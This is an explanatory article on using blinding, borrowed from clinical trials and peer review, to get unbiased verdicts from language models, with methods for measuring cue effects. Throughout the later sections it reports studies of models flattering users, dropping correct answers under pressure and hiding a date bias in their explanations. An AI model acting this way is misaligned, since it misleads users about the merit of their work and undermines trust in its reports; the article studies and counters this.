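# Blinding protocols for getting unbiased assessments from language models

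## Blinding in clinical trials and peer review, and its counterpart in a prompt

People ask language models to judge things like whether an argument holds up, whether a draft is ready to send, or who is right in a dispute. Suppose someone pastes a draft grant application into a chatbot, adds "I wrote this" and asks for a score out of ten. The chatbot gives it an 8. When the same person pastes the same draft into a new conversation and asks for a score without saying who wrote it, the chatbot gives it a 6.

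The draft was the same in both prompts. A model's answers vary somewhat by chance, so a single pair of scores proves little, but if the gap persists over many repeats, the three words about authorship are shifting the score by two points. That makes the score a less reliable measure of the draft's quality. The effect is easy to miss because most people send only one of the two versions.

Medicine and academic publishing have long had the same problem with human judges. Their main remedy is blinding, which means withholding information from someone whose judgement it could sway. In a blinding protocol for a language model, the user leaves that information out of the prompt, the text sent to the model, and may include it in a separate request to see what changes.

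The *assessor* is the person or model that gives the verdict. A *cue* is information that could change the verdict without bearing on the question, like "I wrote this" in the example. A *blinded prompt* leaves the cue out. An *open prompt* is the same prompt with the cue left in. The term "open" comes from open-label trials, in which everyone knows who got which treatment. The *cue effect* is the difference between the verdicts these two prompts produce on the same item, which is two points in the example.

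*Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or favour the user regardless of merit, is the obvious explanation when the cue is "I wrote this", but cues can also affect a verdict in other ways. A model that scores a paper higher because it carries a famous physicist's name, for example, is not flattering the user. Blinding removes the cue in both cases, so it can work even when nobody knows why the cue changes the verdict.

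### Who can be blind, and to what

Blinding was used as early as 1784, when a French royal commission investigating mesmerism blindfolded mesmerists and asked them to pick out objects that supposedly held a "vital fluid", which they failed to do.

Blinding is now mostly associated with randomised trials, which assign patients by chance to the new treatment or a comparison, often a placebo. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* defines blinding as concealing that assignment from the participants, the clinicians who treat them and the research team. These groups can distort a trial in different ways.

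Patients who know which treatment they received may expect more or less from it. According to *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, that knowledge can also change how closely they follow the protocol, whether they seek treatment elsewhere and how they rate the result. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of 12 trials that randomly assigned patients to a blinded or an unblinded group. In trials of complementary medicine, patients who knew their treatment reported effects that were larger by 0.56 standard deviations, a difference that would itself count as a medium-sized treatment effect by the usual convention.

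If carers (the doctors, nurses and therapists) know which patients got the new treatment, they may give those patients more attention or additional treatments. The groups then differ in more than the treatment being tested. Trial methodologists call this performance bias.

Outcome assessors, who may never have treated the patients, judge outcomes such as whether a wound has healed, how severe the angina is, or what an X-ray shows. If they know which treatment a patient received and hope that it works, they may see healing where a blinded colleague would not. This is called observer bias (also detection bias or ascertainment bias).

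Allocation concealment is different from blinding and applies earlier, while the trial is still recruiting. It keeps the recruiting doctor from knowing which group the next patient will join. A doctor who knows that the next slot is a placebo can hold back a patient who seems likely to benefit, and then the groups differ before treatment starts. Researchers can conceal allocation in any trial, including a surgical trial in which they can't blind the surgeon.

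The term "double-blind" doesn't specify who was blinded, and many different people could have been. Moustgaard and colleagues call it ambiguous, and the reporting guidelines for trials advise against it. It is better to state who did not know what. The same applies to prompts. The phrase "a blinded assessment by a language model" means little without a description of what the user removed.

### What changes when assessors know

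The cleanest test of observer bias is to have two assessors judge the same patients, one who knows the treatment and one who does not. Few trials do this. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) searched the literature for such trials and got usable results from 21, with 4,391 patients. Most of the outcomes required judgement, such as whether a fracture had healed or how badly a patient's nerves were damaged.

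Their measure takes a moment to unpack. The odds of failure in a group are the number of patients who failed to get better divided by the number who did. The odds ratio divides the odds in the treated group by the odds in the control group, so that a value below 1 favours the treatment. Hróbjartsson and colleagues worked out an odds ratio from each kind of assessor and then divided one by the other:

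ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from unblinded assessors ÷ odds ratio from blinded assessors

A result below 1 means the assessors who knew the treatment saw a bigger benefit. The pooled result for the 21 trials was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so knowing the treatment exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average.

In the raw counts, unblinded assessors recorded 18% fewer failures than blinded assessors in the control groups (563 against 686) and 35% fewer in the treated groups (421 against 649). They were more lenient with all patients, especially those they knew had received the new treatment.

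Open and blinded assessors agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial, yet reclassifying about 3% of patients would have removed the difference between their estimates of the treatment effect. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't rule out bias. Someone who compares a dozen open and blinded verdicts by eye and finds that nearly all match could easily be wrong to conclude that the cue does no harm.

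One of the best-known cases is a trial of plasma exchange for multiple sclerosis. Neurologists who knew which patients had received the treatment found a significant effect, while those who didn't know found none. Hróbjartsson and colleagues warn against relying on this trial too heavily, since the pattern appeared at only some time points and for only one of the two treatments tested.

The same group later repeated the study for outcomes that assessors score on a scale, such as the severity of an illness. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) gives the result as 0.23 standard deviations in favour of the treatment (interval 0.06 to 0.40). In 2025 a team that included Moustgaard updated the evidence with 66 trials and 9,451 patients. Pooling 43 of the trials directly gave a ratio of odds ratios of 0.71 (0.55 to 0.92), and adding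 estimates for the other 23 made no important difference.

For example, a trial might have 100 people in each group, with 50 in the control group failing to recover. If blinded assessors count 41 failures in the treated group, the odds ratio is about 0.70. Multiplying that by 0.71 gives about 0.49, the odds ratio unblinded assessors would get by counting 33 failures. They would count eight more treated patients as recovered because they knew what those patients had taken.

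The 2012 ratios varied widely around their average, from 0.02 to 14.4 in single trials, and in 6 of the 21 trials the unblinded assessors were not more optimistic than the blinded ones. Hróbjartsson and colleagues describe one trial in which the bias probably favoured the older treatment. It compared a new pill with the established intravenous form of the same drug, which the assessors presumably trusted more. Some assessors may also try so hard to be fair that they judge the treatment they favour too harshly. A cue biases assessors in the direction of their expectations, and an outsider can't always guess that direction beforehand.

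Blinding may matter most for questions with the most room for judgement, but the evidence for this is weak. The 2012 figures were 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones, but this trend could easily be chance (P = 0.27), and the larger 2025 analysis found no significant association either. None of the 2012 trials had a truly objective outcome such as death, so the comparison that would settle the question, between subjective and objective outcomes, is missing.

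### Why other studies find nothing

A second way to study blinding gives a different answer. Researchers compare trials of the same treatment that did and did not blind their assessors, to see whether the unblinded trials report bigger benefits. Moustgaard and colleagues did this with 397 trials from 46 meta-analyses (each pooling the trials on one question), all with subjective outcomes. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.01, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.18, so on average there was almost no difference. The ratio did not fall as outcomes became more subjective. It was 0.94 for low, 1.05 for moderate and 1.10 for high subjectivity.

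Hróbjartsson also co-authored this study. The team wrote that the result surprised them and suggested several ways to reconcile it with the earlier work.

The first is confounding, because two trials of one treatment differ in far more than blinding. For instance, trials that blinded their assessors had three times the odds of also concealing their allocation properly. Flaws like poor concealment should make unblinded trials look more biased, which would exaggerate the effect of blinding and cannot explain its absence. Other differences could hide the effect. Trials run under everyday conditions, with a broad mix of patients and loose control over who takes their medicine, may be less likely to blind and may also find smaller benefits, which would cancel the exaggeration caused by the lack of blinding.

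Trials can also be mislabeled. A trial may count as blinded although its assessors worked out who had received what, or as unblinded because the published paper never mentions blinding. Such errors make the results of the two groups look more alike. So does the selection of topics, because the method needs topics on which some trials were blinded and others weren't. This excludes topics where researchers always blind because they think it is vital.

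A weakness of the paired design is that few trials use two sets of assessors, and those that do may be unusual. Researchers may go to the trouble when they already suspect a problem, in which case 0.64 and 0.71 would overstate the bias in trials generally.

Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled 47 studies of both sorts. For assessors judging yes-or-no outcomes, they found 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) in within-trial comparisons and 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) in between-trial comparisons. They write in their discussion that the within-trial comparisons showed larger effects, but these two numbers do not support that. They also rated nearly all of the 47 studies at high or probably high risk of bias. Their only between-trial estimate adjusted for other flaws is 1.04, and it comes only from Moustgaard's 397 trials.

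The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest. The lower end of Moustgaard's interval is 0.86, the same as the within-trial figure from Pitre and colleagues, and the interval overlaps with those around 0.64 and 0.71. The designs also answer different questions. Comparing trials shows whether unblinded research reaches different conclusions on average, and perhaps it mostly doesn't. When two assessors judge the same patient, the comparison shows whether knowing the treatment changes what an assessor reports, and the evidence is fairly consistent that it often does. The second question is the relevant one for someone who wants a verdict on a particular draft.

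### One paper under two names

Academic journals send each submission to reviewers, who advise the editor on whether to publish it. Reviewers can see who wrote the paper in single-blind (or single-anonymous) review, but not in double-blind review. The ecologist Charles Fox, writing for LSE (2023), notes that single-blind review is still the most common form in most disciplines, partly because of tradition and partly because people doubt that hiding names is worth the effort.

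Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested how an author's name affects peer review, using one real finance paper. Its authors, both at the same institute, were Vernon Smith, a winner of the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and each was randomly assigned to see only Smith's name, only Inoua's name or no name. The paper was not online, so reviewers could not look it up.

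The cleanest comparison uses the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitation named no author, so that the name appeared only once they opened the manuscript:

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended "reject" | Recommended "accept" or "minor revision" |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua (novice) | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith (Nobel laureate) | 23% | 59% |

Every reviewer read the same paper. The reviewers also answered six standard questions, and they gave better marks on all six when Smith's name was on the manuscript. The name affected even questions they could answer from the manuscript itself, such as whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Blinding is therefore still needed when an assessor is asked narrow, concrete questions.

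The anonymous condition, in the middle row, splits the 42-point gap between the two named versions into a 25-point bonus for Smith, the laureate, and a 17-point penalty for Inoua, the novice. Without it, a reader could not tell whether reviewers were too kind to Smith, too harsh on Inoua, or both.

Some invitations to review named an author. Among the people who replied, 38.5% agreed to review when the invitation named Smith, 28.5% when it named Inoua, and 30.7% when it named no one. Those who agreed after seeing Inoua's name judged the paper less harshly than those who had accepted an anonymous invitation. In ordinary single-blind review, this self-selection would offset part of the novice's disadvantage, enough that the rest was no longer statistically significant.

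That experiment still used a single paper in a single field, with about as large a difference in fame as anyone could arrange, and Smith and Inoua also coauthored the study. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* reports a much broader survey experiment, in which 4,147 scientists from six disciplines rated abstracts with varying author countries and universities. It found little evidence of status bias. The two results can both be right, because a university's name is a fainter signal than a Nobel prize, and rating an abstract for a survey is different from deciding whether to publish a paper. Together they suggest that a name can sway reviewers a great deal but often sways them much less.

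*Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (Fox et al., 2023) provides the best evidence from large numbers of real submissions. It reports a randomised trial at the journal *Functional Ecology* from 2019 to 2022, which Hilda Bastian calls by far the biggest of its kind in *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review* (PLOS Blogs). The trial covered 3,739 submissions, of which 1,432 went out for review. Authors had to put all identifying details on a separate title page, and the journal added that page back to a randomly chosen half of the papers.

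When reviewers could see names, papers whose first authors lived in richer countries, or in countries with better average English, got higher ratings and more invitations to revise. Blinding reduced this advantage, but according to The Bookseller's *British Ecological Society to transition to anonymous peer review*, it made no difference to the gap between men and women in the same trial. Perhaps this journal's reviewers weren't influenced by gender, so there was no gender bias for blinding to remove.

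Evidence from computer science is weaker because its conferences chose their own review policies. Seeber and Bacchelli (2017), in *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?*, examined 21,535 papers from 71 conferences and found fewer newcomers where reviewers could see authors' names. Conferences with different policies may also differ in other ways, which is the same confounding problem that appears in the trial literature.

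Seeber and Bacchelli also present the case for showing names. A reviewer can't rerun an experiment, so knowing that a lab has the right equipment and a record of careful work helps the reviewer judge whether to believe the result. Removing the name discards that information. The lab's record is evidence when the question is whether to believe a measurement, but it has no bearing on whether the conclusions follow from the data, where the name is only a potential source of bias. Reviewers in the Nobel experiment were answering the second kind of question, and the name still influenced them.

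Leaving the choice to authors doesn't work very well either. The publisher IOP encouraged authors to anonymise their papers but didn't require it. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations*, which covers 156,015 submissions to IOP's physics journals, reports that more prestigious first authors were less likely to anonymise theirs. People who gain from a cue tend to leave it in, and the same could happen in a prompt when the person who wrote the text decides whether to say "I wrote this".

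### From the trial to the prompt

Most of the roles in a trial have a counterpart when someone asks a model for a verdict.

| In a trial | In a prompt |
|---|---|
| Patient | The draft, argument or claim under assessment |
| Knowledge of the patient's treatment | The cue |
| Carer | Anyone who edits or summarises the item before the assessor gets it, including another model |
| Outcome assessor | The model |
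| Experimenter | The user who writes the prompt |
| Data analyst | Whoever turns the reply into a verdict, usually the user again |
| Patient's expectations | None |

Much of the work of blinding in medicine goes into the patient, with matching pills and sometimes even sham operations, because a patient's expectations can affect the outcome. A prompt needs none of this, since a draft has no expectations that could change its quality. When a user describes a quarrel with a colleague and asks who was right, however, the item being assessed is an interested party's account, much like an outcome that a patient reports. Deleting "I" and "my colleague" will not remove its slant.

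A user who knows who wrote an item can bias the assessment even when the model doesn't know. In a chat window, one person chooses the item, phrases the question, reads the answer and decides whether to ask again, jobs that clinical trials take care to divide among different people. That person knows which answer they want. They may ask "is there anything wrong with this?" about a rival's argument and "does this work?" about their own, or rerun the prompt after a bad score and stop after a good one. Fixing the question, the scale and the number of runs before seeing any reply helps. Asking for a score or a choice from a list also helps, because an unblinded reader given a page of polite prose has to decide how favourable it was.

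*Functional Ecology*'s procedure with the title pages is a good template for preparing the text. The user first makes the blinded prompt by removing every identifying detail, then makes the open prompt by adding one line to it that restores the cue, so the two differ only in that line. A user who instead writes a natural open prompt first and trims it tends to change the tone and the question along with the cue, and afterwards can't tell which change moved the score.

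Allocation matters less than in a trial, since each item can go into both prompts. It matters again when a user has two hundred drafts and can run each only once. A random draw should then decide which drafts keep their names, for the same reason that a doctor recruiting patients for a trial shouldn't know which group the next patient will join.

A model that keeps no memory between calls has one large advantage over human assessors as a test subject. It can judge an item with the cue and again without it, and the first verdict can't affect the second. A reviewer who has seen Vernon Smith's name cannot forget it, so Huber and colleagues needed different people for each condition and thousands of invitations to get enough of them. The trials with two sets of assessors had a similar problem. Hróbjartsson and colleagues listed five things other than blinding that might separate the two assessments,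 such as a different profession or a long gap in time, and every one of their trials had at least one. With a model, the cue is the only difference between the two assessments, which makes paired measurement practical to do routinely.

Some chatbots store facts about the user from earlier conversations, or let the user save a standing description of themselves, and either can put the cue back into a prompt that looks clean. The cue can also carry over if the second verdict is requested in the same conversation. Both requests therefore have to start in new conversations with memory off, and go to the same version of the model with the same settings. Even then, a model may recognise a well-known author from the text alone, as human reviewers sometimes do.

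Estimates of bias from medicine can't be applied directly to a language model. A figure like 0.71 averages over many assessors with different hopes, some of whom are biased in the opposite direction, so their errors partly cancel. A single model is one assessor, so asking it fifty times averages out the random variation in its answers but not its bias. There is also no reason to expect a model's bias to match a neurologist's or a finance professor's in size or direction, so a cue's effect on a given model has to be measured on that model.

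## Measuring how far a cue moves the verdict

Asking a model whether a cue influenced it is not a reliable test. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six models choose the better of two answers to a question, each labelled with a false date. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it was dated 2025 and the second 1950 than when the dates were swapped. It never mentioned the dates in its explanations.

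The user therefore has to compare verdicts:

1. Prepare a blinded and an open prompt for each item.
2. Run both prompts several times, each time in a new conversation. Alternate between them, so that an unannounced update to the model affects both.
3. For each item, average the runs of each prompt and subtract the blinded average from the open one.

The two prompts must be identical except for the cue, even in their punctuation. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, asked four models which of two people, if either, a passage supported, then asked again after adding typos or slang or removing punctuation. At a realistic level of noise, Llama-3.1-8B changed between 4.3% and 12.3% of its verdicts, depending on the kind of noise, and GPT-5.4 changed about 2%. Most of the changes were from "neither" to one of the two people. A user who retypes a draft to remove the author's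 name could introduce a few typos and mistake their effect for the effect of removing the name.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how much verdicts vary by chance by having GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini score the same answers 50 times each on a ten-point scale. Repeated scores for one answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points. With that much noise, two single scores have to differ by about 1.7 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If the user averages ten runs of each prompt, a gap of about 0.5 points is enough.

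Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, can make verdicts more consistent. At temperature 0, the share of single verdicts that disagreed with the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise because it can also change the result. Suppose a model answers "yes" 60% of the time without the cue and 90% of the time with it. At temperature 0 it would answer "yes" to both prompts, which would hide the cue's effect. A much smaller shift, from 55% to 45%, would look like a complete reversal.

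### Scores, choices and logit differences

Scores are the easiest verdicts to compare because the cue effect is one score minus another. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) measures this effect for Llama-3.1-8B, whose average score was 5.84. The negative version of a prestige cue lowered its scores by 0.3 to 0.5 points in all nine subject areas tested.

When the verdict is a choice, such as "accept" or "reject", a cue's effect can be measured by the flip rate, which is the percentage of items whose verdict changed, or by the net shift, which is the change in the percentage of items accepted. If, out of 100 items, the cue turns ten rejections into acceptances and ten acceptances into rejections, the flip rate is 20% and the net shift is zero. Published figures don't always distinguish between the two. Marioriyad and colleagues define their measure as the share of verdicts that change, but their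 numbers for dates are differences in how often the model chose the first answer, which match the share that changed only if every change goes the same way.

A choice between two answers can also make a small difference look decisive. In Yagubyan's experiment, the average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for one model and 0.36 for the other, yet the models regularly picked a winner.

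The *logit difference* is a finer measure for yes-or-no questions. Before a model writes a word, it assigns a probability to each word it could write next. The logit difference compares two of them:

logit difference = ln(probability of "yes" ÷ probability of "no")

The logit difference is 0 when "yes" and "no" are equally likely, about 1 when "yes" has 73% of their combined probability, and about 2 when it has 88%. Negative values mean "no" is more likely. The cue effect is the logit difference on the open prompt minus the logit difference on the blinded prompt.

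In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) used this measure on decisions such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. The average change, ignoring direction, was 1.34 for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. Starting from even odds, a rise of 1.34 takes "yes" to 79%, and 3.85 takes it to 98%. But if "yes" starts at 99.9%, a fall of 3.85 leaves it above 95%, so the model would still nearly always answer "yes". A large logit effect shows that the cue influences the model's output, but not necessarily that it changes the decision.

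The measure requires access to the model's next-token probabilities, and Miller recommends using them only when the model does not reason before answering. In other cases, the user can run the prompt many times and count how often the answer is "yes".

### Signed and absolute effects

Once every item has a cue effect, there are two ways to average them:

mean signed effect = sum of (open − blinded) ÷ number of items

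mean absolute effect = sum of |open − blinded| ÷ number of items

The vertical bars mean that the minus sign is dropped, so a fall of two points counts the same as a rise of two.

In this invented example, a user asks a model to give each of five claims a score out of ten for how well the evidence supports it. The open prompt adds the name of the organisation that made the claim. Each score is the average of ten runs.

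| Claim | Blinded | Open | Signed effect | Absolute effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 8 | +2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | +2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 5.6 | 5.6 | 0 | 1.6 |

The names moved four of the five scores by two points, but the changes cancel out in the average, so a user who looked only at that row would miss them. The signed effect shows whether a cue makes the model more generous or harsher overall, while the absolute effect shows how far the cue moves a typical verdict. The absolute effect matters more to someone who wants a verdict on one particular claim.

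The mean signed effect can also be zero because the user chose an unhelpful direction to call positive. Suppose claims 1 and 3 came from a university and the others from a lobbying group. If the user expected the model to favour the university, a rise for a university claim and a fall for a lobbying claim should both count as positive. The mean signed effect is then 1.6 instead of zero. The user should choose the direction before seeing the scores, because it is easy to find a grouping afterwards that makes the effects look consistent.

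### The noise floor

Random variation tends to cancel out of the signed effect because some errors are positive and others negative. The absolute effect counts every difference as positive, so the variation can't cancel out, and even a cue that does nothing will appear to have an effect.

If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.60, the figure in Yagubyan's data, two runs of the same prompt would differ by about 0.7 points on average. Two ten-run averages would differ by about 0.2. This difference, which appears even when nothing has changed, is the *noise floor*.

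The user can measure the floor by running the blinded prompts in two batches, each with as many runs as the open prompts get. In the invented example, a second blinded batch might score the five claims 6.2, 4.9, 7.3, 4.0 and 5.9. Those scores differ from the first batch by 0.14 points on average, so an absolute effect of 1.6 is far above the floor, though an effect of 0.2 would not have been. The user should compare the effect with the floor and shouldn't simply subtract the floor from it, because random errors make some real effects look smaller and others larger.

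A permutation test does the same job for a single item. The user pools the ten open and ten blinded scores, shuffles them into two groups of ten many times, and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much as the real ones. If that almost never happens, chance is a poor explanation for the real difference. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) applies the same idea to free text by measuring how similar the replies are in meaning.

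*When Names Change Verdicts* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested 11 models on decisions in areas like hiring, lending and medicine. Across 300 pairs of prompts that differed only in punctuation or a synonym, about 5% of the verdicts flipped, which gives the floor for comparison. Changing a person's name or other demographic details flipped 2.2%, rewording the facts positively or negatively flipped 5.0%, and changing the credentials of a source flipped 5.8%. On average, the last two effects are barely distinguishable from the floor, although the paper presents them as substantial biases. The 22.6% flip rate for credentials in financial decisions is much more convincing evidence of bias.

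The floor also depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.6 flipped only 1.3% of its verdicts across all three kinds of change, so a floor of 5% is probably too high for it and could hide a real effect.

### The placebo prompt

The open prompt contains the cue, which also makes it longer than the blinded prompt. A model may react to the extra text regardless of its content. The *placebo prompt* checks for this by replacing the cue with an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

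In *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a small model trained on French seemed to do better on English test questions when a block of French–English vocabulary came first. Relevant vocabulary raised its score by 2.33 percentage points, but random, unrelated vocabulary raised it by 2.60, so the gain did not come from what the words meant. The gain had originally looked bigger, at 5 to 9 points on three of the tests, because the two prompts being compared also asked for the answer in different languages.

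An experiment on sycophancy shows how useful a placebo can be. In *Towards a Science of Evals for Sycophancy*, andrejfsantos (2025) gave Mistral 7B multiple-choice science questions, and it answered 75% correctly. When the prompt also said "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option, accuracy dropped to 41%. Sycophancy seems the obvious explanation for the 34-point drop.

The added sentence also mentions the wrong option one more time, though, and a model might pick "Answer B" just because it appears more often. Further versions of the prompt separated these explanations:

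| Added text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| The user's opinion, naming a wrong option | 41% |
| "I think the answer is", with no option | 74% |
| An irrelevant sentence containing the option's name | 56% |
| The same irrelevant sentence without the option's name | 68% |

The unfinished opinion accounted for about one point, and repeating the option's name accounted for 12, the gap between the last two rows. That leaves about 22 points for sycophancy, or two-thirds of the original estimate. This split comes from one small model and assumes that the three effects add up, which nobody checked. Research on sycophancy often confuses it with other effects of the prompt. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, reviewed five ways of measuring sycophancy and found that two, asking "Are you sure?" and inserting misleading keywords, don't separate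 it from ordinary sensitivity to the prompt.

The last row of the table also shows that the choice of placebo matters. An irrelevant sentence about a shop or a book led to a seven-point drop, while the unfinished opinion led to a one-point drop. It is safer to use two or three placebos. *The Quine Test* (2026) did so when measuring how closely models' answers matched their earlier ones after the models read a description of themselves. The match was 0.979 when the researchers only repeated the questions, 0.954 after a passage about ocean currents, 0.943 after one about everyday scenes and 0.918 after the self-description. About half of the apparent effect of the self-description also appeared with unrelated text.

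A placebo must not hint at the cue. If the cue is "I wrote this draft", then "I saved this draft" is a bad placebo because it suggests that the user is the author. "The office opens at nine" is better. Official-looking labels can cause the same problem. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, put credible but uninformative badges on pairs of equivalent summaries. For three of five small models, nearly all the movement from the blinded verdicts was toward the badge. That figure measures only the direction of the movement, so it could be high even if few verdicts changed.

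With scores from all three prompts, the user can subtract the placebo score from the open score to get the effect of the cue's content, and subtract the blinded score from the placebo score to get the effect of adding any text at all.

Even then, the result applies only to the wording of the cue that was tested. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several ways of signalling a person's race or gender, such as a name or a dialect. Using only one would have given a different direction of bias from the majority in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender.

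### A hundred calls on five texts

The invented example ran each of five claims ten times with each of two prompts, for a total of 100 calls to the model. Those calls are evidence about only five claims. More runs would make the scores for those claims more precise but would provide no information about other claims.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two sources of uncertainty. Prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from the choice of questions. Averaging more runs per question reduces only prediction noise.

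To estimate the cue's average effect on claims in general, the user should therefore treat each claim as one observation. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in an average, is the standard deviation of the five signed effects divided by the square root of five:

2 ÷ √5 ≈ 0.9

With so few claims, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.5 to +2.5. The test shows clearly that the names moved some of these scores, but it gives almost no information about whether names raise or lower scores on average. Counting the runs as 50 independent pairs would give a standard error of about 0.3, which is far too small. Miller warns against this kind of pooling. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, lists it among the common errors in psychological research on language models, where researchers have treated 1,000 replies from one model as if they came from 1,000 people.

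The same 100 calls would give a better estimate of the cue's general effect if they covered 50 claims, with one run of each prompt per claim. If the effect varied as much between claims as it does here, and single runs were as noisy as Yagubyan's, the standard error would again be about 0.3, but this time it would be valid. No individual claim would have a reliable score, however. Repeated runs are therefore more useful for assessing one draft, and testing more drafts is more useful for deciding whether a cue is generally safe to leave in.

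The drafts also need to be reasonably independent. Five paragraphs from one report share an author, a subject and a style, so the cue may shift the verdicts on all five in the same way. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test.

A test on five texts can't meet the usual 5% significance standard on direction alone, even if all five scores move the same way. If the cue has no effect, each score is as likely to rise as to fall, so all five will move the same way by chance in 2 of 32 cases, or about 6% of the time.

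### A stable verdict can still be wrong

A model that gives every draft a 7 has a cue effect of zero, so it would pass every test described here but be useless as an assessor. Tapwal and colleagues call insensitivity to cues necessary but not sufficient for trusting a judge's explanations, and the same is true for trusting its verdicts. A blinded prompt may also leave other biases in place, such as a preference for the option listed first.

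The blinded score can still be wrong. In the invented example, the model gave claim 1 a 6 without the organisation's name and an 8 with it. The test shows that the name made the difference, but if the evidence for that claim deserved an 8, the open prompt produced the more accurate score. To find out how accurate the blinded verdicts are, the user needs to try the blinded prompt on items with known answers, for example by checking whether the model scores a sound argument higher than a copy with a deliberate error.

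## Hiding what the user believes or wants

Suppose a manager pastes a page of text into a chatbot with the message "I'm convinced our team should move to a four-day week. Here's my case for it. Doesn't it hold up?" The manager needs to know whether the reasons support the conclusion, but the message reveals what the manager believes, how firmly, who wrote the text and which answer would be welcome.

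Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that signs of what the user believes or wants affected all five AI assistants they tested. For example, the assistants often gave up a correct answer when the user merely asked whether they were sure.

A user's view can reach the model by six routes, and some of them lie outside the prompt that the user types:

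| Route | Example | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated opinion | "I'm convinced that..." | Delete it and ask about the claim |
| Claim of authorship | "Here's my case" | Write "the argument below" |
| Leading question | "Doesn't it hold up?" | Ask for a score, or name both possible answers |
| Earlier turns | An hour spent drafting the argument with the same chatbot | Start a new conversation |
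| Stored memory | A saved note that the user campaigns for shorter hours | Turn memory off |
| Custom instructions | "I run a small charity. Be encouraging." | Clear them before asking |

A blinded version of the manager's message might read: "Below is an argument that a team should move to a four-day week. How well do its reasons support that conclusion, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely)?"

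### What a stated opinion does

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how a user's stated opinion affected the answers of seven small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers added a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", to multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. On average, the models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The lowest rate for any model was 46.6%.

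Some of that agreement may come from repetition of the wrong option rather than deference. In the placebo experiment on Mistral 7B, repeating a wrong option's name was enough to lower accuracy, and Wang and colleagues did not control for this.

They tested whether the user's credentials mattered by having the user claim to be a beginner, an intermediate or an expert. The claimed level of expertise changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model, so deleting "as a professor" while leaving the opinion in would reduce agreement very little for these models. Other models may respond more to credentials, as Basu and Chakraborty's results for financial decisions suggest.

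Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied how a user's opinion affects a model's internal processing. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each passing its results to the next. The researchers took questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly until a user stated a wrong opinion. They copied the model's internal state from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, and checked whether this restored the correct answer.

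The user's opinion began to influence the result at around layer 12 of 32, before the model's answer began to settle at layer 17. A small set of attention heads, which move information between parts of the text, carried the opinion. Disabling these heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely reduced accuracy on prompts with no opinion.

The same heads carried the opinion when the user raised it in a later turn, or described the wrong answer without naming it. This suggests that the user has to delete the opinion, because rewording it leaves the cue in place. "Are you sure?" worked through different heads, so keeping opinions out of the prompt doesn't protect the verdict if the user then questions it. Chen and colleagues found the same general pattern in two other small models, though the opinion was spread across more heads.

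Newer models are less swayed by users' opinions. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, asked 17 models whether each of 600 everyday choices was good or bad. They asked each neutral question 30 times and kept the topics on which at least 80% of a model's answers agreed. Then they opened new conversations in which the user stated a preference opposite to the model's usual answer, without giving reasons.

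The share of replies that switched to the user's side ranged from 5.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 55.7% for Mistral 7B. All eight closed models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.6 Flash from 2026, were at or below 17.5%. Up to 20% of a model's neutral answers could differ from its usual one, so a rate of 5% may be partly ordinary variation.

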